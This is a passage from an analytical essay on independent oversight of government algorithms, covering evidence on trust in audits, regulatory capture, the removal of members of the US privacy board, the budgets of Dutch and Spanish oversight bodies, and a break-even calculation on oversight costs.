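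Openness about an institution's own workings doesn't reliably increase trust either. *Transparency and trust*, a study of government websites and similar disclosures, reports three experiments in which transparency was a "hygiene factor", meaning that its presence earned no extra trust. Transparency could even lower trust if people felt the government had not been open enough.

### What election audits do for voters' confidence

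Election audits offer evidence about a watchdog that regularly publishes errors. After many American elections, officials recount a sample of ballots to check the machines. The Brennan Center's *Post-Election Audits* calls one version, the risk-limiting audit, the gold standard. In these audits, officials count paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the right candidate won. If they don't find that evidence, they very likely end up counting every ballot. In a survey cited by the campaign group Verified Voting (2025), 61% of voters wanted such audits in their state after learning about them, and 14% did not. As with AI regulators, people may want the audits without being reassured by them.

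In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) tested whether audits reassure voters, using a sample of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. Some also read that audits had taken place and had not changed the outcome. Others read all of this and that an audit in one state had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote count.

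The bare statement about audits had no effect. Adding a figure raised confidence that the right candidate had won by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and 1% did about as well as 0.02%. Perhaps a specific error makes people more likely to believe that somebody checked. But neither figure significantly raised confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. When Jaffe and colleagues included people who had failed their attention checks, the gain from the 1% version shrank by more than a third and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

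Larger errors did lower confidence. In a separate question, Candidate A had won by 1,000 votes and an audit then found a difference of 10, 100 or 500. People were less confident with a difference of 100 than with 10, and the drop from 10 to 500 was three times as large as the drop from 10 to 100. This seems reasonable, because if officials had credited 500 of Candidate B's votes to A, correcting the mistake would turn a lead of 1,000 into a tie. People in this experiment apparently judged an error by how close it came to changing the result.

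Jaffe and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment in which people chose which of two counties had the more trustworthy result. Differences of 0, 10 or 100 ballots had no consistent effect, though participants weren't told the margin of victory. How officials ran the audit mattered much more. Posting the results publicly made people about 22 percentage points more likely to choose a county than keeping them private. Auditing 10% of ballots instead of 1% added 15 points.

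Using an outside contractor instead of local officials added only 3 points on average, but the effect differed by party. Republicans were 12 points more likely to choose a county with an outside auditor, while Democrats were 5 points less likely. Many Democrats probably had in mind the outside reviews of the 2020 election that Republican legislators had commissioned in Arizona and Wisconsin. This split matters for oversight bodies because being outside the agency is part of what defines them.

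The election's result mattered about as much as the number of ballots audited. When a Republican had won a county, Republicans favoured it by 15 points and Democrats disfavoured it by 14. People who lose a benefit because of a score may react like voters whose candidate lost, whatever an auditor says about it.

A later study had more encouraging results. Shortly before the 2024 election, researchers showed over 6,000 Americans either a one-page visual summary of a real audit from an example jurisdiction or a page about recycling. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* reports that every version of the summary raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections. The most effective version explained the audit in simple steps, and the least effective concentrated on its results. None raised confidence in elections in participants' own area, state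 or country. The published summary of the findings doesn't give the size of the effects. The Elections Group also offers templates for the audit summaries to election officials, so it has some interest in their success.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because people in the earlier one couldn't learn what anyone had done from the phrase "audits were conducted", while the visual summaries showed them. For a fraud score, the equivalent of those summaries might be a page explaining that inspectors drew 500 cases at random, had investigators decide each one without seeing the score, and compared the decisions with the scores.

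Outside experiments, other factors affect trust in elections much more than audits do. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* that nobody compiles the results of American audits in one place, so most voters could hardly have followed them. The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections' *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections* found that trust rose across the political spectrum after the 2024 election, then fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents within a year. Only 60% were confident that officials would count votes accurately nationwide in the 2026 midterms. Changes in auditing probably don't explain such quick swings.

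Evidence may still weaken doubts slowly. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab (2023) cites polls in which the share of Republicans who said they had "solid evidence" that Joe Biden did not legitimately win in 2020 fell from 54% to 33%, while the share who had "suspicion only" rose from 15% to 30%. The combined share fell only from 69% to 63%, so many people seem to have kept the belief after they stopped thinking the evidence for it was solid. Audits were only one of their sources of information, along with court rulings and recounts. The lab also warns that some efforts to promote trust in elections may be counterproductive.

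### Civilian oversight of the police

Police review boards, like algorithm oversight bodies and unlike financial regulators, check part of the government. Some investigate complaints themselves, and some review police departments' own investigations. Others act as auditors who look for patterns across many complaints, and these are the most similar to an algorithm oversight body.

In 2016 Joseph De Angelis, Richard Rosenthal and Brian Buchner, who had all worked in the field, reviewed the American evidence on police oversight models and found little systematic research on how well they work. Much of the available research covered people who had filed complaints, not the wider public. Complainants are often unhappy with the outcome because boards uphold only a minority of complaints. In New York the board can recommend discipline, but the police commissioner decides.

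Studies in New York and Denver found that complainants who met the officer in mediation were much more satisfied than those whose complaints were investigated. But the people who agreed to mediation may already have been less angry, and their complaints were generally less serious. Being satisfied with the process also isn't the same as trusting the police. It is still plausible that being heard matters to complainants, and an algorithm oversight body that handled complaints could give them a hearing even when the agency's decision was right.

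Northern Ireland has one of the strongest police oversight bodies. Since 2000 its Police Ombudsman has had independent investigators and has dealt with all public complaints against the police. In the office's own surveys, roughly four in five people who had heard of the Ombudsman considered it independent, but this measures trust in the Ombudsman rather than in the police. The government also replaced the old police force in 2001 and for ten years recruited equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics. A rise in Catholics' trust in the police could therefore have come from the Ombudsman, the changes to the force, or the end of most of the violence.

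American cities pose a different problem for researchers, because they often create police review boards after a scandal, when trust is unusually low. Trust may then recover whether or not the board does anything. A good study would compare cities that created boards with cities that had similar scandals but did not create them, and would track trust in the police for several years before and after the boards were created.

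### What a body for algorithms could copy

Publishing specific findings is the easiest of these conditions to meet, if the law lets the body override claims of secrecy. A statement that an independent regulator oversees the fraud score would probably achieve as little as the statement that election audits took place. The body should explain in a few steps what it tested and what it found. The agency could include that explanation in its letters to claimants, who are unlikely to look for an audit report.

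The election experiments also suggest describing errors by their effects on people. Suppose auditors find wrong scores for 10,000 of the agency's 200,000 households, but the errors caused only 40 of its 2,000 payment freezes. A headline about 10,000 errors would alarm even the many households whose payments never changed. The body should publish both figures, because leaving out the larger one would look like a cover-up when it emerged. It needs access to case files to calculate the smaller one.

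People also seem to respond slightly to a regulator that can act and does. An oversight body with the power to halt a tool could meet this condition by using that power. An advisory body would have to rely on the agency to act, and report what the agency changed after each recommendation and which recommendations it ignored. If the agency ignores most of them, these reports may justifiably lower trust in the agency.

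Algorithm oversight bodies will find it harder to stay above party politics. Welfare fraud, policing and asylum divide parties almost as sharply as elections do, and the American results suggest that people care who sent the auditor. Election auditors also have the advantage that a vote count has a right answer, and observers from both parties can watch officials count the paper ballots. Some questions about a fraud score also have right answers, such as how many households with frozen payments turned out to be innocent, but the question of whether the score is fair does not.

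Even a successful audit may have a narrow effect. If confidence in software works like confidence in elections, a convincing report on one agency's fraud score will raise trust in that score but do little for trust in a nearby court's bail tool.

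## Capture and the independence of oversight bodies

Capture happens when an oversight body comes to serve the organisations it oversees, or the people who appoint and fund it, instead of the public. It can happen without bribes or threats, for example when the minister whose department uses a fraud-scoring algorithm also chooses its inspector, sets her budget and influences which files she sees.

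### The theory of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants and benefits most from it, because a government can grant favours that a company can't win in a market, such as keeping out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a single new trunk airline since the board was created in 1938.

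Voters put up with this because each loses little. Suppose a rule costs ten million passengers $5 a year each and gives five airlines $10 million each. Every airline has good reason to hire a lobbyist, but no passenger has much reason to spend an afternoon reading about the rule.

Regulators can also come to favour an industry without seeking any personal gain. The legal scholar James Kwak argued that before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators had come to share bankers' outlook because they met bankers constantly, admired them and thought of them as people like themselves. He called this cultural capture. It is most likely when a question is so technical that a regulator can't easily work out who is right and relies on the people she respects. An inspector with no training in machine learning who spends a month with a vendor's engineers is in much the same position.

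Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's essay, think people accuse regulators of capture too readily. A regulator may agree with an industry because the industry is right. Before calling a regulator captured, Carpenter and Moss want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry worked to move it.

### When the state oversees itself

A minister who uses an algorithmic tool may have appointed its overseer, whereas Stigler's airlines had to win over officials whom someone else had appointed. The minister's interests also tend to match the vendor's. At the hypothetical benefits agency, if news came out that the fraud score had frozen payments to 1,700 innocent households, the minister would be embarrassed and the vendor might lose its contract. The households have the most to gain from an honest report, but few of them know that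 software scored them.

A government is not a single actor, though. Opposition parties, courts and audit offices often want to expose a department's mistakes, and a minister can't control all of them.

British ministers have a lot of control over public bodies that are supposed to be independent. Pagel, McKee and Flynn (2025), in *Strengthening the institutions*, examined bodies such as the Met Office, which forecasts the weather, and the Food Standards Agency. Most depend heavily on ministers for money, and ministers have wide discretion in appointing almost all of their leaders. The government could dismantle some of them, including the UK Health Security Agency, with very little scrutiny by Parliament. These bodies don't oversee algorithms, but a regulator for government software would have the same weaknesses if the government set it up the same way.

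### Dismissals at the US privacy board

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether the government's counterterrorism work respects privacy and civil liberties. It normally has five members, needs three for a quorum and can see classified records. It can't order an agency to do anything, but The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) credits its advice with helping Congress decide in 2015 to stop the government from holding phone records in bulk.

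In January 2025 the White House told the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused, lost their posts, and sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained on the board.

Judge Reggie Walton ordered the government to reinstate both men in May 2025. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his warning that unlimited power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The government appealed, and in July the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) suspended his order. The appeal judges thought the government would probably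 win, because the president can fire such officials at will unless a statute clearly says otherwise, and the board's statute doesn't.

The appeal judges then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. In June 2026 the justices ruled 6–3 that the president may fire the commission's members without cause, even if a statute forbids it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies without cause too. In mid-November James was still urging the appeals court to side with the board's former members, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

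The majority based its ruling on the commission's powers to make binding rules, judge cases and sue companies, all of which it counted as executive power. Members of a board that only studies and advises might still be protected from removal by the president, since the majority declined to define the limits of executive power. A body that could order federal agencies to switch off an algorithm would probably be using executive power, so the president could fire its members. Congress might have to create a body without that power if it wants the members to be protected. The decision concerns the federal government, so a state could still create a commission like the one Bunnell proposes, if its own constitution allows it.

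Some supporters of the ruling think independence was always a fiction. In NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, argues that every part of the government has to belong to one of its three branches. The democratic case for this view is that voters can punish a president for a bad decision but can't punish a commissioner. That case is strongest for agencies that make rules for the public and much weaker for a board that only reports on the president's own agencies, because the board's reports leave decisions to the president and give voters more information to judge him by.

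The board kept publishing after the dismissals. Williams explained in a 2025 speech that a policy the full board had adopted the previous October allowed it to release staff reports as long as one member remained. In April 2026 it released a report on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, which sometimes includes messages from Americans. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the staff praised the law and warned that a fall in FBI searches for Americans' information might cause agents to miss threats. Jake Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "a BethCLOB report", combining Williams's first name with the board's acronym, PCLOB.

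Carpenter and Moss would want more evidence before calling this capture. The staff may be right about the law, and Williams did not need pressure to reach her view. The board had split three to two on Section 702 in 2023, when the three Democrats wanted a court to approve most FBI searches for Americans' communications and Williams dissented. The dismissals removed everyone who had outvoted her, and removing members can change what an oversight body publishes even if nobody changes their mind.

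A president can also stop the privacy board from working by leaving its seats empty. In 2017 it had only one member because of unfilled vacancies, and its former chairman David Medine wrote that it could no longer conduct business. Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*, discusses President Trump's removal of every member of another bipartisan body, the commission that certifies voting machines.

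### Budgets, files and jobs

In 2014 the Australian government decided to abolish the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which reviewed agencies' refusals to release documents. The Senate never passed the bill, so the office still existed in law, but ministers were able to stop much of its work without a vote because the government had already taken the money for these reviews out of the budget. The office closed its Canberra premises, and the commissioner, John McMillan, worked from home. The government restored funding in 2016.

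Overseers also depend on agencies and vendors for information. Staff of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) spent years studying the facial recognition that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to check travellers' identities at airports. According to PCLOB's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by TSA* (2025), they reviewed the programme's documents and evaluations and worked with offices in TSA's parent department. The privacy group EPIC reports in *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) that the department's privacy officer had not carried out a required review of the programme, and that TSA had not committed to showing overseers the results of such reviews. Although the staff had more information than New York's task force, they could only point out that the review was missing, not say what it would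 have found.

Vendors' claims are hard to check without a common standard. *US PCLOB staff urge accuracy standards for TSA facial recognition vendors* (Whitford and Hughes, 2025) reports that staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wanted the Department of Homeland Security to set one, so that error rates would not differ between demographic groups. An overseer can get some evidence without the agency's help. Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment* describes how the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, collected feedback from hundreds of travellers at 91 airports. Travellers can tell an overseer whether officers let them decline a scan, but not how often the software misidentifies people.

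Overseers can also become tied to vendors through jobs. Tony Porter, Britain's Surveillance Camera Commissioner until December 2020, soon became chief privacy officer of Corsight AI, a facial recognition company. Fraser Sampson, who took over Porter's duties in an enlarged post, left in October 2023 and within days joined the board of Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops. Such moves raise the concern that later commissioners might treat a possible employer leniently, though neither move shows that a commissioner had favoured a company.

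Research from other fields gives that concern mixed support. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined law firms had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, perhaps because this demonstrated their skill. A software vendor might likewise hire inspectors for their leniency or their expertise. Banning such moves would also make it harder for oversight bodies to recruit people who understand the software.

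### A game between users, developers and regulators

A regulator may do nothing even when nobody has bribed it, threatened it or deprived it of funds. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical game to show why, though the paper is about AI developers in general, not governments that use algorithms.

A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. The players don't have to be perfectly rational, because each tends to copy others in the same role who are doing better. In one version, adoption is worth 4 points each to the developer and the regulator. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it has to punish someone, and punishment costs the developer 1.5. If the user adopts the system, the payoffs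 are:

| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4 | 4 |

In the model, a regulator gets 4 points by doing nothing and fewer by enforcing the rules, so regulators stop enforcing them. Developers then earn 4 points by cutting corners instead of 3.5 by being safe. Users keep adopting the system only if an unsafe one is still better than nothing; otherwise they refuse it and nobody gains. Heavier penalties don't help, because no regulator imposes them.

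All this assumes that the regulator's income depends on adoption. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which uses language models as the players, suggests that this could happen if taxes on AI sales funded regulation, or if governments spent more on regulation as AI use grew. A guaranteed budget would remove the regulator's interest in adoption, but a regulator with a fixed income would still save money by doing nothing.

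Alalawi and colleagues first try rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose the reward is worth 1.5 points after the cost of punishment, and every user adopts. Regulators then benefit from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that share, they catch too few developers to make enforcement worthwhile, so they relax and developers start cutting corners again.

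The outcome improves if users know each regulator's reputation and refuse systems whose regulator has a bad one. A lax regulator then gets nothing, while a strict one overseeing a safe developer gets 3.5 points. Regulators therefore enforce, and developers comply. This version assumes that no users adopt blindly. If some did, a lax regulator would still get 4 points from each of them. With the same numbers and safe developers, a regulator would then score higher by enforcing only if more than one user in eight checked its reputation. The exact fraction depends on the invented costs, but a minority of careful users can protect the rest.

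Conditional trust fails when enforcement is too burdensome for regulators. If enforcement takes 5 points from a strict regulator instead of 0.5, the regulator loses a point overall even when everyone trusts it. Regulators then stop enforcing the rules, and careful users may turn down flawed systems that would still have helped them. *Trust or Check?* (2026), a related model that treats trust as checking less often, likewise finds that checking has to be easy, or companies can shift more and more risk onto users.

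A benefits claimant can't refuse the fraud score, so her distrust has no consequences for the overseer. People with a choice, such as councillors voting on a contract or legislators renewing an overseer's budget, could act as the model's careful users. The model leaves out regulators who care about the work itself, and it includes many regulators to compare, while a country may have only one overseer for government software. Alalawi and colleagues say researchers still need to test the model's predictions against real regulators.

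### How well the safeguards work

Pagel and colleagues propose seven reforms for Britain's scientific bodies, including legal protection, qualified leaders, new funding models, oversight by Parliament instead of ministers, and freedom to publish. They base these on a review of how the bodies work now. Such a review is a good way to find where ministers could interfere, but it can't show how much any one reform would reduce interference.

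Fixed terms are weak protection on their own. LeBlanc's term ran until January 2028. Under *Parsons v. United States*, an 1897 Supreme Court case listed in Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), a term limits how long an official may serve but doesn't by itself prevent an earlier dismissal. A statute needs to specify who may remove an official and for what reasons, and governments have to obey it. In a 1992 study of central banks, Alex Cukierman and two co-authors found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often central bank governors lost their jobs. These are only correlations, but they are some evidence that written protection works where governments respect it.

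The Netherlands offers one encouraging example of giving the legislature a say in appointments. Its parliament nominates candidates for the board of the Netherlands Court of Audit, whose members serve until they are 70, and the Court has one of the better records of finding faults in government software. But the Dutch system differs from others in many ways, and legislatures can also fail to act. The terms of Bulgaria's judicial inspectors expired in 2020, and parliament had still not elected successors when the EU's top court ruled on the matter in 2025. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. A quorum rule prevents one member from acting as the whole board, but it also lets a president halt the board's work by firing enough members, as the privacy board's history shows.

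Protected funding seems to help only if appointments are protected too. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees companies, gets its funding from the central bank instead of an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the president's choice as acting director, told the central bank that the bureau didn't need its next instalment. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court* (2026) describes a court fight over whether Vought could fire up to 90% of the staff. The administration later sought to lay off around half of those who remained, and the appeals court sent that plan to a lower court for review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

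Of these safeguards, a legal right to documents is the best supported, because access most clearly separated the oversight bodies that found faults from those that didn't. The law has to cover vendors as well as agencies, or an agency can truthfully reply that it doesn't hold the code. Oversight bodies also need money for staff who can understand the documents.

A duty to publish stops a minister from withholding a report, but the Australian Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt was public and still left out his office's doubts about whether the scheme was legal. A better rule would also require the oversight body to publish dissents and any changes the agency requested to the draft. The US privacy board's 2023 report let readers see both sides of a three-to-two split. Its 2026 staff report could not include a dissent from another member because the board had only one.

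Seats for affected people are the hardest safeguard to assess. In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a theoretical argument that regulators should share all their information with a public interest group and give it a place in negotiations. An industry would then have to win over both the group and the regulator, and rival groups could compete to replace one that became too lenient. A claimant on the board would probably ask why the agency freezes payments before investigating, a question a statistician might not think to ask.

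### Whether the public can spot a captured body

Pagel and colleagues commissioned a poll in which Britons of all political parties supported independent public bodies. Most respondents opposed giving an incoming government more control over these bodies, even a government they had voted for. But wanting the bodies to be independent doesn't help people tell whether they are. In the earlier probability example, capture lowers *d*, the chance of catching a faulty tool, but citizens may keep reading each clean report as if *d* were still 0.8.

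Reactions to the privacy board's airport report show how little people can learn from headlines. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the board had given the technology "a relatively clean bill of health". EPIC stressed the missing review and the need for more oversight. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* presented it as support for new limits on the technology. The report criticised the department, even though Williams had released it without a quorum vote, which might have led people to expect a whitewash.

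People can learn more about a body's independence from its track record than from any single report. Suppose an independent body finds a serious fault in 30% of the tools it examines, while a captured one reports a fault in only 5%. A citizen initially thinks a new body is equally likely to be either. After three clean reports, she should be about 71% sure that it is captured, and after ten, about 95% sure. But if agencies have become so careful that an independent body would also find faults in only 5% of tools, she can learn nothing about the body's independence from the ten clean reports. A captured body could also mislead her by publishing minor faults and hiding serious ones. Even in the simple case, she would need five years to become 95% sure if the body issued two reports a year.

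## What oversight costs, and whether existing institutions could do it

A specialist oversight body can cost as little as a few million euros a year, while the Dutch government has set aside more than €11 billion to make amends for the childcare benefits scandal. These figures alone don't show that oversight saves money, because they leave out most of its costs and such a body might not have prevented the scandal. Governments already pay for auditors, ombudsmen and courts, which might do the same work.

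### What the bodies spend

The algorithm coordination unit at the Dutch data protection authority had €1 million in 2023. The government planned to give it €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter to the lower house of parliament. The money does not cover audits of individual tools. Experts advised the unit not to take on new goals, partly because €2 million would not be enough to pursue them.

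The authority as a whole costs much more. Its budget was €45.2 million for 2024 and about €49 million for 2025, according to Privacy-Web, and a parliamentary inquiry recommended at least €100 million. The Dutch MP Barbara Kathmann proposed an extra €10 million, citing the authority's estimate that it needed €7.1 million to improve its oversight of algorithms and AI.

Spain created a separate agency, AESIA, to supervise AI in government and business. It can issue binding reports on whether a public body may keep using an AI system. The initial plan was for 41 staff and spending of €5.0 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries. The agency also runs test environments for companies, designs certificates and promotes the use of AI, so only part of that money would pay for checking government tools. Its ministry covers its costs until it has a budget approved by law (BOE, Spain's official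 gazette, 2025). The Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026) lists new agreements and contracts worth about €6.7 million over three years, including €2 million for university chairs in AI.

The Spanish plan costs about €122,000 per post, so an audit that takes one person a year would cost roughly that much. The plan put only 15 of the 41 posts in the two departments responsible for testing, reports and certification. If each of those 15 people completed one audit a year, they would need 29 years to audit the 433 AI systems that the Netherlands Court of Audit counted in the Dutch government.

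More money may not be enough, because specialists are scarce. The plan allowed €73,000 to €77,000 a year for each technical specialist in those two departments, including the employer's costs, and many private employers can pay far more. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, had set aside four posts for work under the EU's AI Act, but concluded after a few trial investigations that it needed more posts (*Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening*, 2026). It also found its methods for supervising financial products almost useless for checking high-risk credit models, so it has to build new expertise. The AFM oversees companies, but an ombudsman used to reading letters and case notes would probably have the same trouble with software.

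### Work and delay for agencies

Agencies also have to spend money. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. These sums are far below €122,000 because checking a supplier's documents and procedures takes much less work than investigating how a tool affects people.

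Suppose an audit of the invented fraud score includes visits to 500 randomly chosen households with low scores. At €300 per visit, the agency pays €150,000. Most of these households will have done nothing wrong, but they will have to find their payslips and answer questions so that auditors can better estimate how much fraud the score misses.

Delay is the hardest drawback of oversight to measure. If the Home Office summarised 50,000 asylum interviews a year and saved the 23 minutes per transcript measured in its pilot, holding the tool back for six months would take up about 9,600 extra hours of officials' time, roughly a year's work for six people. Delay can also do much more serious harm. Revenue NSW's later tool shielded vulnerable debtors from automatic seizures, so a long approval process would have left some of them without money for food or rent.

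### What failures have cost

Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the Australian government's total bill for repayments and compensation after Robodebt at A$2.4 billion. The Federal Court approved the last large part, A$475 million in extra compensation, on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

Most of the A$2.4 billion is not a loss in the ordinary sense, because the government was never entitled to the money. The Independent reports that A$1.76 billion of the total consisted of false debts that the government cancelled or refunded. The government had collected only A$751 million of those debts, according to The Conversation, so it had demanded about A$1 billion that it never received.

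The rest, A$112 million in interest and A$475 million in compensation, is a better guide to the damage. The second settlement also allows up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. These amounts total about A$660 million.

The Dutch total is much larger. In March 2026 the government told the upper house that it expected to need no more than €11.6 billion for the whole recovery operation, which it hopes to finish by the end of 2027 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). This figure partly reflects political choices about compensation, such as the promise of at least €30,000 to most recognised victims, whatever they had lost. In July 2026 a minister responded to press reports that some people may have received too much (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*,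 2026). The scandal also had causes besides the risk model, such as a law that officials read as requiring parents to repay everything over a small mistake. An algorithm auditor might have fixed the model without addressing that rule.

Smaller failures can be expensive too. Bunnell quotes testimony by the New York Civil Liberties Union that the errors in Colorado's benefits system wasted several hundred million dollars.

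### A break-even calculation

Oversight pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a failure by at least *C*/*L*, where *C* is the yearly cost of oversight and *L* is the cost of one failure. In the table, €5 million is about the size of Spain's planned oversight budget. The €40 million column adds an invented €35 million for agencies' extra work and delays.

| Cost of one failure | Reduction needed if oversight costs €5 million a year | Reduction needed if oversight costs €40 million a year |
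|---|---|---|
| €11.6 billion | 0.04 percentage points | 0.34 percentage points |
| €1 billion | 0.5 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| €100 million | 5 percentage points | 40 percentage points |

The calculation assumes that the body prevents a failure altogether, that it has no other benefits, and that the government treats a 1% chance of losing €1 billion as equal to a certain loss of €10 million. It also does not account for the years between paying for oversight and avoiding a failure.

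At the lower cost, the body would cover its cost by preventing one scandal as expensive as the Dutch one every 2,300 years. But the Dutch scandal is among the most expensive on record, and a government planning a new body should expect smaller failures. Suppose that without oversight a country has a €1 billion failure every 25 years on average. If oversight costs €5 million a year, it would have to prevent one in eight of these failures to break even. At €40 million a year, it would have to prevent all of them. Whether oversight is worth it therefore depends much more on the burden it puts on agencies than on the body's own budget.

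An oversight body can also save money by stopping a failure early. If the €1 billion builds up evenly over four years and the body halts every failure after two years, it saves €500 million per failure, or an average of €20 million a year. That easily covers the cost of the cheaper version of oversight, but only half the cost of the more expensive one.

This doesn't show that a real body would achieve the reduction. The Australian Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and the scheme continued, and the Dutch data protection authority existed during most of the benefits scandal. But repayment totals leave out most of the harm to people. The Royal Commission linked Robodebt to several suicides, and a refund doesn't make up for years of fear or a broken marriage. If a government valued that suffering as highly as the money, *L* would double and oversight would need to prevent only half as many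 failures.

### The case for using existing institutions

National auditors, ombudsmen and data protection authorities already have offices, lawyers and legal powers. Adding ten software specialists to one of them costs much less than founding an agency that also needs a director, a press office and a building. Some also have a reputation for independence that a new body would need years to earn. Existing bodies also have a better record. The Netherlands Court of Audit found faults in six algorithms, and New York's State Comptroller audited city agencies after a purpose-built task force failed to get information from them.

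Inspectors general, who audit and investigate a government department or agency from a protected post, have also had successes. In 2019 the inspector general for the Los Angeles police found inconsistencies in how a data-driven programme picked people to watch. The department ended the programme the following month, although activists had already been fighting it.

Claimants can also use existing complaint offices without knowing whether software was involved in a decision. A claimant whose payments have stopped often doesn't know this, so she can't tell whether to complain to an algorithm regulator. According to the Tweede Kamer letter, experts whom the Dutch government consulted in 2022 warned that another complaints desk could add to a "lokettenjungle", a jungle of counters.

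Spanish law requires anyone who proposes a new agency to explain why no existing body could do the job and to show that the new agency would not duplicate the work of existing ones. The annex on alternatives in the plan for AESIA, however, mostly compares legal forms for the new agency, such as a state agency and a state-owned company.

| Institution | What it can do | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
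| National auditor | See agencies' records, choose its own subjects, report to parliament | Power to order changes, and time to examine more than a few tools |
| Ombudsman | Hear complaints, investigate, recommend | Staff who can test accuracy, and cases from people who don't know they were scored |
| Data protection authority | Demand documents, stop data processing, impose fines | A mandate to ask whether a lawful tool works, and authority over judges' work |
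| Inspector general | Search one department's records and question its staff | Distance from the government, and a view across departments |
| Court | Compel evidence and make binding rulings | Technical staff, and any role until somebody sues |
| Dedicated body | Hire specialists and compare tools across government | A track record, political allies and often a secure budget |

### Ten authorities in the Netherlands

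The Dutch government plans to rely on existing institutions to enforce the AI Act. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) describes a proposal to divide the work among ten authorities. Financial regulators would supervise AI in finance, and the health inspectorate medical devices. The procurator general at the Supreme Court would supervise high-risk systems in most courts, and the president of the highest administrative court would supervise that court's systems.

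The main reason is that organisations would keep dealing with regulators who know their field. Areas without an obvious regulator, including education and most of employment, would go to the data protection authority, so that several more bodies would not have to build the same expertise. The authority would coordinate the other nine together with the inspectorate for digital infrastructure.

Members of parliament from five parties questioned the plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). They asked who would take the lead when responsibilities overlap, how ten authorities would interpret one law in the same way, and where they would all find AI experts. The last question seems the hardest to answer. If a country can recruit only twenty good algorithm auditors, each of the ten authorities gets two and will struggle when one leaves.

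The government had also not decided how to fund the oversight. It was considering new money or a shift of existing funds. A shift could mean that an authority checks more algorithms but does less of its other work.

### Tools that nobody examines

Defenders of a dedicated body reply that a harmful tool can go unexamined even if every existing institution does its job properly. The national auditor may choose nine other algorithms this year. The ombudsman receives few complaints about the fraud score because the agency mentions only a "routine review" in its letters. The data protection authority finds that the agency may lawfully use income data, and no claimant sues. The agency keeps freezing the payments of 1,100 innocent households that live on temporary work.

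If four institutions each have a 20% chance of examining any given tool over five years, and they choose independently, none of them will examine about 41% of tools. The share is probably higher in practice, because auditors and ombudsmen follow the same news and tend to investigate the same scandals.

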